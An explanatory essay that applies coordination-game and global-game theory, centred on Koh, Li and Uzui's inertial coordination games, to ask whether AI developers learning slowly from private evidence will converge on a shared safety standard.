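# Can slow private learning about AI risk lead developers to a shared safety standard?

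## The choice between a shared safety standard and existing practice

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each have evidence about the dangers of those systems that their rivals cannot see. Each must choose between following a shared safety standard, which is worth much more if its rivals follow it too, and keeping its existing practices. Economists study such choices as coordination games, in which the best action for one player depends on how many others take it. *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025) shows that the outcome of one broad class of these games depends on how fast the players learn. This result bears on whether AI developers will end up at a shared safety standard if they learn about danger slowly, each from its own evidence.

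Slow private learning leads developers to a shared safety standard if the standard is risk-dominant, which means that a developer who expects half of the others to adopt it does better by adopting it too. If it is not, slow private learning draws developers back to existing practice, even when most of them began by adopting the standard and all of them would be better off under it. This result also requires that evidence of danger raise the payoff from adopting, that developers' errors be unrelated to one another, and that learning be slow in an exact mathematical sense. These conditions are doubtful for AI developers.

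Developers have recently spoken as if they want such a standard. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other industry leaders said within days of one another that AI development needs to slow down. Amodei hoped that the leading labs could agree on common safety standards. Three of those labs plan an industry standards body, which they want to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. ABC News listed obstacles including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump. We can use a coordination game to study when competition prevents developers from adopting a shared standard.

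### Two developers, two actions

Suppose there are only two developers, and each either adopts the standard or stays with existing practice. A developer that stays gets a payoff of c, whatever the other does. A developer that adopts gets θ (theta) if it adopts alone and θ + 1 if both adopt.

| | Other developer adopts | Other developer stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt** | θ + 1 for each | θ for the adopter, c for the other |
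| **Stay** | c for the one that stays, θ for the other | c for each |

The fundamental, θ, is the part of a developer's payoff from adopting the standard that does not depend on anyone else. Fewer accidents and less legal liability raise θ, while the cost of running the tests and writing the documentation lowers it, and it can be negative. The working assumption, which may be wrong, is that θ rises as frontier AI becomes more dangerous, because a developer then has more to gain from good safety practices.

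The 1 in the table is the extra value of the standard when the other developer follows it too. θ is measured in units of that extra value, so θ = 0.6 means that the standard on its own is worth six-tenths as much. With many developers, Koh and colleagues replace the 1 with λ (lambda), the share of developers that adopt, and the payoff from adopting becomes θ + λ.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own action, so an agreement to play one needs no outside enforcement. In the table, it is an equilibrium for both developers to adopt the standard if θ + 1 is at least c, and for both to stay with existing practice if θ is no more than c. All the numerical cases from here on use c = 1, so both outcomes are equilibria when θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is below 0, a developer does better by staying even if its rival adopts, and if θ is above 1, it does better by adopting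 even if its rival stays.

In the middle region, each developer adopts the shared standard if it expects the other to adopt it, and otherwise keeps its existing practice. Both adopting the standard and both keeping existing practice are therefore equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one occurs.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Game theorists have two main ways of ranking equilibria in such a case. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) describes both as they appear in John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book on their general theory of equilibrium selection.

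An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium. In the developers' game, when θ is between 0 and 1, joint adoption gives each developer a payoff above 1, while joint staying gives each exactly 1. Joint adoption is therefore payoff-dominant throughout this range.

Risk dominance compares what a player loses by switching alone from each equilibrium. A developer that switches from joint adoption to staying loses θ + 1 − c, and one that switches from joint staying to adopting loses c − θ. Harsanyi and Selten multiplied the two players' losses at each equilibrium and called the equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominant. Since the two developers are identical, joint adoption is risk-dominant when θ + 1 − c > c − θ, which simplifies to θ > c − 1/2.

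A more intuitive way to reach the same threshold is to consider a developer that has no idea what its rival will do and so assigns a probability of one half to the rival adopting. Adopting then has an expected payoff of θ + 1/2 and staying has a payoff of c, so the two tie at θ = c − 1/2. In *Global Games*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, Yildiz gives the general rule that the risk-dominant action in a symmetric game with two players and two actions is the best response to that even-odds belief. Koh and colleagues similarly define the risk-dominant action for their large population as the best action for a player who knows θ and believes that half the population adopts. They count the tie in favour of adopting.

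Two values of θ on either side of the threshold show how the rankings can part company.

| With c = 1 | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each if both adopt | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Payoff to a lone adopter | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Payoff from staying | 1 | 1 |
| Average payoff from adopting at even odds | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of the other adopting at which a developer breaks even | 40% | 60% |
| Payoff-dominant equilibrium | both adopt | both adopt |
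| Risk-dominant action | adopt | stay |

At θ = 0.6 the two criteria agree, and adopting is worthwhile for a developer if there is only a 40% chance that the other will adopt. At θ = 0.4 they conflict. Both developers would still be better off under the standard, with a payoff of 1.4 each instead of 1, but each must be more than 60% confident that the other will adopt before adopting is worthwhile. Koh and colleagues use these same values, θ = 0.4 and c = 1, in an example where three-quarters of the players start out adopting. Everyone ends up staying with existing practice under slow learning, while the initial adoption lasts under fast learning.

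When the criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, arguing that rational players can rely on collective rationality, but they conceded in a postscript that their case for it was weak. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) test the intuition with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You both do best if you both accept, but many people would hesitate, even after talking to the stranger. The bet's payoffs have the same proportions as those in the developers' game at θ = 0.1, where adopting makes sense only if the chance of adopting alone is at most 10%. Van Damme and Carlsson also cite laboratory experiments in which subjects often failed to reach the equilibrium that was better for all of them. So the fact that a safety standard would benefit every developer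 is poor evidence that developers will adopt it.

Risk dominance is less clear-cut with more than two developers. Van Damme and Carlsson compared four ways of selecting an equilibrium and found that they generally give different answers when there are more than two players. In the developers' game, all four give the same threshold, θ = c − 1/2, because the payoff from adopting rises linearly with the share of others who adopt. A standard that works only if everybody follows it would be much harder to establish. Suppose there are five developers, and adopters receive a payoff of 1 if all five adopt and nothing otherwise. Van Damme reports that when players are slightly uncertain about payoffs, a player should adopt only if the payoff from keeping existing practice is less than one-fifth. Harsanyi and Selten's criterion gives a slightly higher limit of about 0.28. A standard for preventing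 the release of a dangerous capability might well be of this kind, since a single developer that doesn't follow it could release the capability.

### Whether AI competition has this shape

Two recent models of AI competition have the same three regions as the developers' game. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, and both risk losing all future profits whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of the state of safety. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is intermediate, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

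*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a simpler race in which players either always develop safely or always develop unsafely. All-safe and all-unsafe are both equilibria when the maximum chance of disaster from unsafe development is between about 0.52 and 0.92. If an opponent is equally likely to choose either strategy, safe development pays more only when that maximum is above about 0.66. Between about 0.52 and 0.66, players are therefore in the same position as the developers at θ = 0.4, where mutual safety is an equilibrium and pays more than mutual unsafe development, but the unsafe strategy is risk-dominant.

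These models also differ from the table in a way that raises concerns about applying it. In both models, a developer that presses ahead earns more when its rival holds back, whereas in the table staying yields c whatever the rival does. Suppose instead that a developer that stays gains an extra amount g when the other adopts, perhaps by taking some of its customers. At θ = 0.6, staying becomes risk-dominant if g is above 0.2. If g exceeds 0.6, staying yields more whatever the other developer does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which joint adoption would be better for both but is not an equilibrium. Neither developer then has a reason to adopt on learning that θ is 0.6.

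*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that a lab that adopts safety norms alone pays for disclosure, outside verification and documentation but gets nothing back from competitors that do not adopt them. It calls this a "classic coordination failure". But a lone adopter also loses out in a prisoner's dilemma. The situation is a coordination game only if a developer would want to keep to the standard once its rivals had adopted it, which depends on how much business a holdout could take from adopters.

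The size of g also affects how informative promises are. Van Damme recounts the game theorist Robert Aumann's argument that a player who benefits from the other's cooperation, whatever they themselves intend to do, will always promise to cooperate, so the promise carries no information. A developer that intends to stay with existing practice has this motive to mislead its rival when g is positive, but not when c is fixed.

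### A warning about labels

Economists call an action "safe" if its payoff is fixed and "risky" if its payoff depends on what others do. Koh and colleagues use the words this way, as do van Damme and Carlsson. In the developers' game, adopting the safety standard is therefore the "risky" action and continuing existing practice is the "safe" one, the reverse of what someone thinking about AI safety would expect. The term "risk-dominant" can also confuse, because it concerns the risk of a mismatch with other players, not the risk from AI. At θ = 0.6, the "risky" action is the risk-dominant one. From here on, the two actions are called "adopt" and "stay".

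### What developers know, and what they know about each other

So far both developers have known θ. In practice each has to estimate it, largely from private evidence: unpublished results of tests for dangerous capabilities, incidents during internal use, and the behaviour of unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh note that a firm's internal capabilities are often private until deployment, and they find that a longer delay before rivals can see these capabilities makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. As a remedy, Amodei proposed in September that independent evaluators get offices, access badges and company laptops, which gives an idea of how much information stays inside the companies. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow.

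Koh and colleagues model private evidence as a series of noisy readings, each equal to the true θ plus a random error. Every developer receives one reading per period and averages its readings, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The precision of its estimate is one divided by the variance. A test whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25 and so a precision of 4. Precisions add up, so three such tests give a precision of 12 and cut the standard deviation to about 0.29. If a developer runs one such test per period, its precision grows in proportion to time. This is slow learning under Koh and colleagues' theorem, where the dividing line is growth with the square of time.

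The model also requires conditionally independent evidence, meaning that for a given true θ, one developer's errors are unrelated to another's. Their readings will still tend to agree because they all track the same θ. Suppose θ is 0.4, and one developer's tests average 0.5 while another's average 0.3. Under independence, the first developer's overestimate does not make an overestimate by the second any more or less likely. If both had relied on the same flawed benchmark, they would probably have erred in the same direction.

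A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement that all the developers hear together can come close to creating common knowledge, but private test results cannot, however accurate they are. In the main version of the model, the share of developers that adopt at the start is common knowledge, but θ is not, and developers do not observe how many others adopt later. Two developers might each have strong evidence that θ is 0.6, which would be enough for both to adopt if each could count on the other to do the same. But neither has seen the other's results. The first must also wonder what the second believes about the first's results, and the second has the same uncertainty about the first.

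## Why private uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium

If θ is common knowledge and lies between c − 1 and c, there are two equilibria, one in which every developer adopts and one in which every developer stays. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, found that a little private uncertainty about θ removes one of them. In a global game, chance picks the payoffs from a wide class of possible games, and each player observes them with some error. For games with two players and two actions, they proved that the players choose the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink towards zero. The proof assumes only that players avoid any action that is worse than the alternative whatever the other player does, that they expect each other to do the same, and so on.

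### Working inwards from the extremes

Suppose each developer's evidence gives it a reading equal to θ plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ (sigma). If every value of θ seemed equally likely beforehand, a developer's best estimate of θ is its reading. That reading is also its best estimate of a rival's reading, but with a standard deviation of √2 × σ because both readings contain errors.

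Morris and Shin (2003), in *Global Games: Theory and Applications*, work through a game equivalent to the developers' game with c = 1. Their method gives the following results for σ = 0.2.

A developer adopts if its estimate is above 1 and stays if its estimate is below 0, regardless of what it expects the others to do. A developer with an estimate of 0.9 would not adopt alone, but it knows that any rival with an estimate above 1 will adopt, and it puts the chance that a given rival's estimate is that high at 36%. Even if all the other rivals stay, adopting has an expected payoff of 0.9 + 0.36 = 1.26, more than the 1 from staying, so the developer adopts too. The same reasoning works for every estimate down to 0.78, where the chance that a given rival's estimate is above 1 is 22% and adopting and staying have the same expected payoff.

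Every developer can work this out, so each knows that rivals with estimates above 0.78 will adopt. That makes adopting worthwhile at somewhat lower estimates, so the region in which developers adopt spreads downwards again. The region in which they stay spreads upwards from 0 in the same way.

| Round of reasoning | Developers certainly adopt above | Developers certainly stay below |
|---|---|---|
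| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two regions meet at 0.5, which is c − 1/2. In the only strategy that survives, a developer adopts if its estimate is above 0.5 and stays if it is below, so there is only one equilibrium. The rounds are steps in the developers' reasoning, although Koh and colleagues show that they can be reinterpreted as periods of time.

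The argument needs both extreme regions. If it were common knowledge that θ could never exceed c, no estimate would lead a developer to adopt regardless of its rivals, and everyone staying would always be an equilibrium. The prediction that developers will adopt at θ = 0.6 therefore depends on their thinking it possible, though not necessarily likely, that the standard would be worthwhile even for a lone adopter. Morris and Shin stress that the mere possibility affects behaviour however small the errors are.

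### The developer at the threshold

There is a shorter way to see why the regions meet at c − 1/2. The adoption threshold, μ* (mu-star), is the estimate at which a developer is indifferent between adopting and staying. Rivals with higher estimates adopt and those with lower estimates stay, so for a developer whose estimate is exactly μ*, the adoption share is the share of rivals with higher estimates.

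This developer has no idea how its estimate ranks among the others, so it thinks every adoption share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With many developers, fewer than 10% of the others have higher estimates if θ is more than 1.28σ below its own reading, and it gives that a probability of 10%. Fewer than 30% do if θ is more than 0.52σ below its reading, which it gives a probability of 30%, and the same holds for any other percentage. On average, it therefore expects half of the others to adopt. Adopting is then worth μ* + 1/2 and staying is worth c, so μ* = c − 1/2.

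The developer is equally unsure of its rank whatever the size of σ. If the errors are a hundred times smaller, it knows θ a hundred times more accurately, but its rivals' estimates are also a hundred times closer together.

The same reasoning explains the one-fifth limit for a standard that works only if all five developers follow it. A developer at the threshold thinks it equally likely that none, one, two, three or all four of the others will adopt the standard, so it puts the chance that all four will at one in five.

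The size of the errors does affect how many developers adopt at a given θ. At θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2, about 69% of developers have estimates above 0.5 and adopt. With σ = 0.02, almost all of them do. At θ = 0.4, about 31% adopt when σ = 0.2 and almost none when σ = 0.02. Morris and Shin conclude that this outcome is inefficient, because joint adoption is better for everyone as soon as θ is above 0, but players acting separately on accurate private information adopt only once θ reaches 0.5. More accurate private testing would not lower that threshold.

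### Why exact common knowledge is different

A tiny error rules out an equilibrium that exists when there is no error. Suppose errors can't exceed 0.01 and a developer's reading is 0.6. The developer knows that θ is at most 0.61, well short of the level at which anyone would adopt alone. But a rival may have a reading of 0.62. That rival would have to consider that a third developer may have a reading of 0.64, and the third that a fourth may have 0.66. After twenty steps, the chain reaches a reading of 1, where adopting becomes the better choice regardless of what others do. With errors a tenth as large, the chain takes two hundred steps to get there. With no errors, everyone's reading is 0.6 and everyone knows this, so the chain never starts.

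Nobody reasons through two hundred steps, but Morris and Shin argue that developers don't have to. They can reach the same choices by estimating θ, treating every adoption share as equally likely, and choosing the action with the best expected outcome. This shows only that a developer who follows this rule would behave as the theory predicts. Experiments would have to test whether people do follow it.

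### Public information

Developers also learn some things together. Suppose a government institute publishes an assessment of frontier AI that gives an estimate y of θ, with an error whose standard deviation is τ (tau), and that all the developers read it. Each then combines y with its private reading. Morris and Shin show that there is still only one equilibrium if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π,

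and that otherwise there are several for some values of y. Christian Hellwig, in work on currency attacks from the same period, also found that uniqueness requires private information to be precise enough relative to public information.

Developers' own evidence can be more accurate than the public assessment and still not guarantee a single equilibrium. With σ = 0.2, several equilibria are possible when τ is below about 0.25. With σ = 0.02, they are possible when τ is below about 0.076, nearly four times σ. When both errors are small, guaranteeing a single equilibrium requires private precision to grow at least in proportion to the square of public precision.

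Suppose the published estimate is 0.4, with τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. In one equilibrium, developers adopt if their combined estimate is above roughly 0, and in another only if it is above roughly 1. Existing practice is risk-dominant at θ = 0.4, and with private evidence alone most developers would keep to it. A good public assessment makes general adoption possible again but doesn't guarantee it.

Public information also has an outsized effect when there is only one equilibrium. If σ = 0.2, τ = 0.3 and the published estimate drops from 0.5 to 0.4, a developer that cared only about θ would need its private reading to be 0.04 higher to compensate. A developer at the threshold of 0.5 needs it to be about 0.35 higher, because it knows that all its rivals have seen the same bad news. Morris and Shin call the ratio of these two increases the publicity multiplier, which is about eight here.

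A unique equilibrium need not be the risk-dominant one. Yildiz considers public and private information that both become exact, at rates chosen to keep the equilibrium unique. The threshold can then be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the public estimate. In one such case, a public estimate of one-third puts the threshold at about 0.61 instead of 0.5. The risk-dominant prediction therefore requires private evidence to far outweigh public evidence, but AI developers read many of the same published evaluations and incident reports. Kuhle and Grafenhofer (2019) found in *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* that accurate private information about what rivals are doing can also restore several equilibria.

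Morris and Shin consider two players who announce their readings before choosing, as developers might by sharing their results. In the developers' game as described so far, one equilibrium has both telling the truth and adopting whenever it would benefit them jointly, which is when θ is 0 or more. But if each gains even slightly from the other's adoption, full honesty is no longer an equilibrium, for the same reason that Aumann gave for distrusting promises. AI developers probably do gain from each other's adoption, since one developer's accident could bring regulation or public hostility on all of them. If so, each should expect its rivals to exaggerate the case for the standard.

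### Beliefs about rank

Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, trace the uniqueness result to players' rank beliefs. A player's rank belief is the probability it gives to its own payoff parameter being higher than its opponents'. They show that each player has only one reasonable action if the players are nearly certain of one another's rank beliefs, nearly certain of this certainty, and so on. Noisy readings are one way to produce such beliefs.

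With private evidence alone, a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a given rival's reading is lower than its own, whatever its own reading is. A public estimate changes this. If the published estimate is 0.4, with τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, a developer with a private reading of 0.7 thinks there is an 86% chance that a given rival's reading is lower. It suspects that its own reading is high by chance, or at least that its rivals' readings are less favourable to adopting. Developers with high readings therefore expect few rivals to adopt with them, and adoption can stop spreading from one reading to the next.

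An earlier draft, *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007), uses this to answer critics who objected that real economic information rarely comes as a true value plus noise. In their account, uniqueness requires only that beliefs about rank don't change abruptly from one player to the next. In the simplest case, every player considers itself typical.

We can quantify this, though on intuition alone I would expect it to be a weak point in applying the theory to AI.

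Suppose every developer believes there is a 70% chance that its own evidence favours the standard more strongly than a given rival's does, and they all know this about one another. There is still only one equilibrium, but the threshold is 0.7 instead of 0.5. At θ = 0.6, accurate private evidence would lead almost everyone to stay, even though adopting is risk-dominant. The developer with the most advanced models has some reason to believe this, because it has probably seen dangerous capabilities that its rivals have not.

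Developers may also choose how much of a standard to follow. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions when a single number such as θ is uncertain. But they found that which equilibrium survives can depend on fine details of the errors. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, showed that even uniqueness can fail when two players have more than two actions and are unsure about the whole table of payoffs. The prediction at c − 1/2 applies when developers choose only between adopting and staying.

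### Laboratory tests

Experimenters have tested the theory by paying students to play such games, and the early results were encouraging. In *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) gave each subject a noisy signal of the payoffs in a game with five possible states. Play converged to the risk-dominant equilibrium whether information was private or common. However, the risk-dominant action in that game also had the best worst-case payoff, so the subjects may just have been cautious.

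A larger experiment separated these explanations. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) found that subjects with common information chose thresholds between the global-game prediction and the payoff-dominant one, while those with private information came closer to the prediction. The working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions of 15 participants each in Frankfurt and Barcelona, 13 sessions with common information and 12 with private information. In each of 16 rounds, subjects made ten choices between a secure action, which paid 20 or 50 points, and a risky action, which paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was between 10 and 90, and a higher Y required fewer people. In most sessions, the risky action needed ten of the 15 to succeed at Y = 40 but only five at Y = 60. Subjects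 with common information saw Y itself, and each of the others saw a private number within 10 points of it.

The risky action corresponds to adopting and Y to θ. These are the thresholds for first-time participants in the sessions with that rule:

| Value of Y (or signal) above which subjects choose the risky action | Secure action pays 20 | Secure action pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff-dominant prediction | 20 | 50 |
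| Risk-dominant prediction | 44 | 67.4 |
| Global-game prediction for private information | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Average with common information | 37.8 | 52.6 |
| Average with private information | 42.0 | 57.0 |

When the secure action paid 20, the thresholds of subjects with private information almost exactly matched the global-game prediction. When it paid 50, their average threshold was about midway between that prediction and the payoff-dominant threshold. The theory was better at predicting the direction of changes, as thresholds rose when the secure action paid more and when success required more people. Common information lowered the threshold for success by about 2.5 points on average, without making outcomes less predictable.

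Heinemann and colleagues could explain the common-information results fairly well by assuming that each subject thought every other player had a two-thirds chance of taking the risky action. In the developers' game, that belief would put the threshold at about 0.33, so developers would adopt at θ = 0.4. But the experimenters chose the two-thirds figure to fit the data, and they warn that it may be an artefact of their design.

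Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, found a more serious conflict with the theory. Pairs of subjects received signals with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 20, or saw the state exactly. As signals became more precise, thresholds moved towards the efficient point, where both players do best, and not towards the risk-dominant point, as the theory predicts. When asked what they expected, subjects with precise signals were too optimistic that their partner would take the risky action, and those with noisy signals were too pessimistic. Their estimates of the state were accurate on average, especially when signals were reasonably precise. People who are more confident about the facts seem to become more confident about each other, which under the theory should not happen near the threshold.

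If developers share this tendency, better private evidence would help them adopt a standard that is payoff-dominant but not risk-dominant. The number of players also matters. Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairs reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium even in unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after coordinating successfully in an easier version of the game. The handful of frontier developers falls between these sizes. Developers also have far more at stake than the students in the Frankfurt and Barcelona sessions, who learned after every round how many others had taken the risky action.

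## How slow learning leads to the risk-dominant action

Players in a global game choose once, using the evidence they already have, but AI developers choose repeatedly as their evidence accumulates. Koh and colleagues model this by repeating the game over many periods and giving every developer a new private reading of θ in each period. Adopting the standard in period t yields θ + λ(t−1), where λ(t−1) is the share of developers that followed it in the previous period. Staying with existing practice still yields c.

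This one-period delay is called inertia. Developers can change their action freely in every period, so inertia is not a switching cost. A safety standard could plausibly have such a delay, because the trained auditors, shared tests and public trust that make it worth following this year come from the developers that followed it last year. As evidence from bank runs, Koh and colleagues cite Iyer and Puri (2012), who used minute-by-minute data on an Indian bank's depositors and found that their decisions to run depended partly on how many others they believed had already run. This supports the assumption of a delay, but it isn't evidence of how fast depositors learn.

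Developers know the starting adoption, λ₀, but after that they don't see even their own payoffs, which would let them work out θ. This is a strong assumption, since a company usually has some idea whether a practice benefits it. The model also has too many developers for any one of them to influence the others by moving first, so each takes the action with the higher expected payoff in the current period.

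### How the threshold moves

In period 1, every developer knows that a share λ₀ has been following the standard, so each adopts if its estimate of θ is at least the first adoption threshold, μ*(1) = c − λ₀.

From period 2 on, a developer must estimate how many others adopted in the previous period. Suppose its belief about θ in period t has mean μ and variance η²(t), which is one divided by the belief's precision. A rival's estimate in the previous period was θ plus an independent error with variance η²(t−1). The developer's best guess of that estimate is therefore also μ, but with variance η²(t−1) + η²(t). The spread, defined as the square root of this sum, measures how unsure the developer is about what a rival believed one period ago.

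The rival adopted if its old estimate was at least μ*(t−1). The developer thinks that the probability of this is Φ([μ − μ*(t−1)] / spread), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. This probability is also the share of developers that it expects to have adopted. At the threshold, adopting and staying are worth the same, which gives the law of the threshold:

μ*(t) + Φ([μ*(t) − μ*(t−1)] / √(η²(t−1) + η²(t))) = c.

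The left side rises with μ*(t), so each period has exactly one solution. The delay removes the problem of multiple equilibria. The path of thresholds doesn't depend on θ, which only affects the share of developers above the threshold in each period, λ(t) = Φ([θ − μ*(t)] / η(t)).

If nobody adopts at the start and developers get only one reading, the threshold falls each period just as it does in each round of reasoning in a global game. But each developer only needs to consider what its rivals did in the previous period, rather than think through many rounds. New evidence in each period changes this process by shrinking the spread.

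Koh and colleagues illustrate the model with c = 1, θ = 0.6 and λ₀ = 0.2, so adopting is risk-dominant but only a fifth of developers adopt at the start. Suppose each reading has a standard deviation of 1. The first threshold is 0.80. In period 2, a developer with an estimate of 0.573 thinks there is a 42.7% chance that a given rival's estimate was at least 0.80 in period 1. Since 0.573 + 0.427 = 1, the new threshold is 0.573. The table shows this case and the opposite one, in which θ = 0.4 and three-quarters of developers adopt at the start.

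| Period | Threshold if λ₀ = 0.2 | Adoption at θ = 0.6 | Threshold if λ₀ = 0.75 | Adoption at θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 42% | 0.250 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.573 | 52% | 0.439 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.522 | 55% | 0.481 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.500 | 62% | 0.500 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.500 | 84% | 0.500 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 99.9% | 0.500 | 0.1% |

Both thresholds are almost exactly 0.5 by period 10. Adoption takes much longer to settle because many developers' estimates are still on the wrong side of the threshold.

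In the second case, slow learning undoes a standard that was already widespread. At first, 44% of developers drop out because their first readings are below 0.25. The others can't see this, but they expect some developers to have dropped out, so they need more favourable evidence to continue. More of them then leave, and the process repeats. This happens without developers becoming more pessimistic about the standard itself, since their estimates of θ average 0.4 throughout.

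Both outcomes reverse if developers know θ exactly from period 1. With θ = 0.6 and λ₀ = 0.2, adopting is worth 0.8 in the first period, which is less than 1, so nobody adopts. Adopting is then worth only 0.6, so nobody ever does. With θ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.75, adopting is worth 1.15 at first and 1.4 from then on, so everyone adopts for good.

### Where slow learning ends and fast learning begins

The main result of the paper, Theorem 1, covers the cases between a single reading and immediate knowledge. It has two halves:

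- If precision eventually grows no faster than t^(2−ε), for some ε above zero, the threshold tends to c − 1/2. In the long run, all developers take the risk-dominant action.
- If precision eventually grows at least as fast as t^(2+ε), the threshold stops short of c − 1/2. There is then a range of values of θ for which all developers end up taking the action that is not risk-dominant.

Both halves assume that precision grows without limit, so developers eventually learn θ. The second half holds except when exactly half of developers adopt at the start, because the threshold then begins at c − 1/2 and never moves.

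Learning is well within the slow range if developers run one test per period and every test is equally accurate. Fast learning requires tests that keep getting better, or many more of them. For total precision to grow with the cube of time, the evidence from period 10 must be 271 times as precise as the evidence from period 1, and the evidence from period 100 almost 30,000 times as precise.

In the first version of the paper, from September 2024, Koh and colleagues argue that the dividing line doesn't depend on errors being normally distributed, because beliefs become approximately normal as evidence accumulates, as long as the errors have bounded variance and meet some regularity conditions. The dividing line also stays the same if others' adoption has more or less weight in the payoff, although the risk-dominance threshold then changes. Under some conditions, developers can have different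 beliefs about initial adoption and still all use the same threshold from period 2 on.

### Why the square of time matters

The first half of the theorem follows from how the threshold moves. The threshold always lies between c − 1 and c and moves in only one direction, so its steps add up to less than 1. Each step is no larger than the one before, so the latest of t steps is no larger than their average, which is less than 1/t.

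With one equally accurate test per period, the spread shrinks more slowly than this, in proportion to 1/√t, so the ratio of the step to the spread must go to zero. Since Φ(0) = 1/2, the law of the threshold becomes μ* + 1/2 = c, and the threshold ends up at c − 1/2. More generally, if precision grows like t^p, the spread shrinks like 1/t^(p/2). That is slower than 1/t exactly when p is less than 2, which is why the cutoff for precision growth is the square of time.

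The threshold hardly moves from one period to the next compared with how unsure developers are about one another. A developer at the threshold can't tell whether a rival was just above or just below the threshold in the previous period, so it expects half of its rivals to have adopted the standard. The same uncertainty about rank produces the risk-dominant outcome in a global game.

To see why the threshold freezes under fast learning, we can rearrange the law:

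μ*(t) − μ*(t−1) = spread × Φ⁻¹(c − μ*(t)).

The last factor depends only on where the threshold is. With c = 1, it is about −0.52 at a threshold of 0.7 and about −0.25 at 0.6. If the spread is 0.001, a threshold near 0.7 can therefore fall by only about 0.0005 in one period. A developer with an estimate of 0.6 at that point knows that adopting is risk-dominant, but it is also practically certain that its rivals' estimates were far below 0.7 in the previous period, and therefore that none of them adopted. Only developers with estimates within a few thousandths of the old threshold have any doubt about what the others did. Under fast learning, the spread shrinks so quickly that the threshold never covers the remaining distance.

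The theorem doesn't cover the case where precision grows exactly with the square of time, as it would if a developer ran one test in the first period, two in the second, three in the third and so on. In this case the threshold still reaches c − 1/2, as it does under slow learning. If it stopped short, then by the rearranged law every step would be at least some fixed fraction of the spread. The spread shrinks like 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the steps would add up to more than the whole available distance, which is impossible. But reaching c − 1/2 can take a very long time. If each test has a standard deviation of 0.01 and developers follow this testing schedule, it takes nearly two billion periods before half of them adopt at θ = 0.6.

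### Private knowledge and common knowledge

Developers who each end up knowing θ perfectly can still behave as if they had never been able to rely on one another, even though private learning does bring people close to common knowledge in some settings. As Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026) recount in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, Cripps, Ely, Mailath and Samuelson (2008) showed that if there are only finitely many possible signals, people who each learn the truth over time also come close to commonly knowing it.

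In the developers' game, θ and the readings can take any value, so there are always developers with slightly different estimates, and adoption can spread from those with higher estimates to those with lower ones. If developers only needed to learn the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether models can help a novice build a particular weapon, this spread might never start. Adoption could then stay at its initial level even under slow learning.

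In Rospuskova and colleagues' own model, the answer can also depend on what players know about each other's information. Each player benefits from taking a risk only if conditions are good and all its neighbours in a network take the risk too. Players also see the signals of everyone within a certain distance. If they stand in a line and need high confidence to act, nobody ever takes the risk, however far they can see and however well they know the conditions. If they stand on a two-dimensional grid and can see far enough, they can coordinate. This is because a player on the line always sees one signal that a given neighbour hasn't seen, and a single signal is unpredictable, while a player on the grid sees many such signals, whose average is predictable.

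### When slow learning helps

Learning speed matters only for some values of θ. Koh and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that the long-run threshold lies between c − λ₀ and c − 1/2, and that each threshold in between can result from some pattern of learning. If c = 1 and a fifth of developers adopt at the start (λ₀ = 0.2), everyone eventually adopts when θ is above 0.8 and everyone stays when it is below 0.5, however fast they learn. If three-quarters adopt at the start instead, learning speed matters only when θ is between 0.25 and 0.5.

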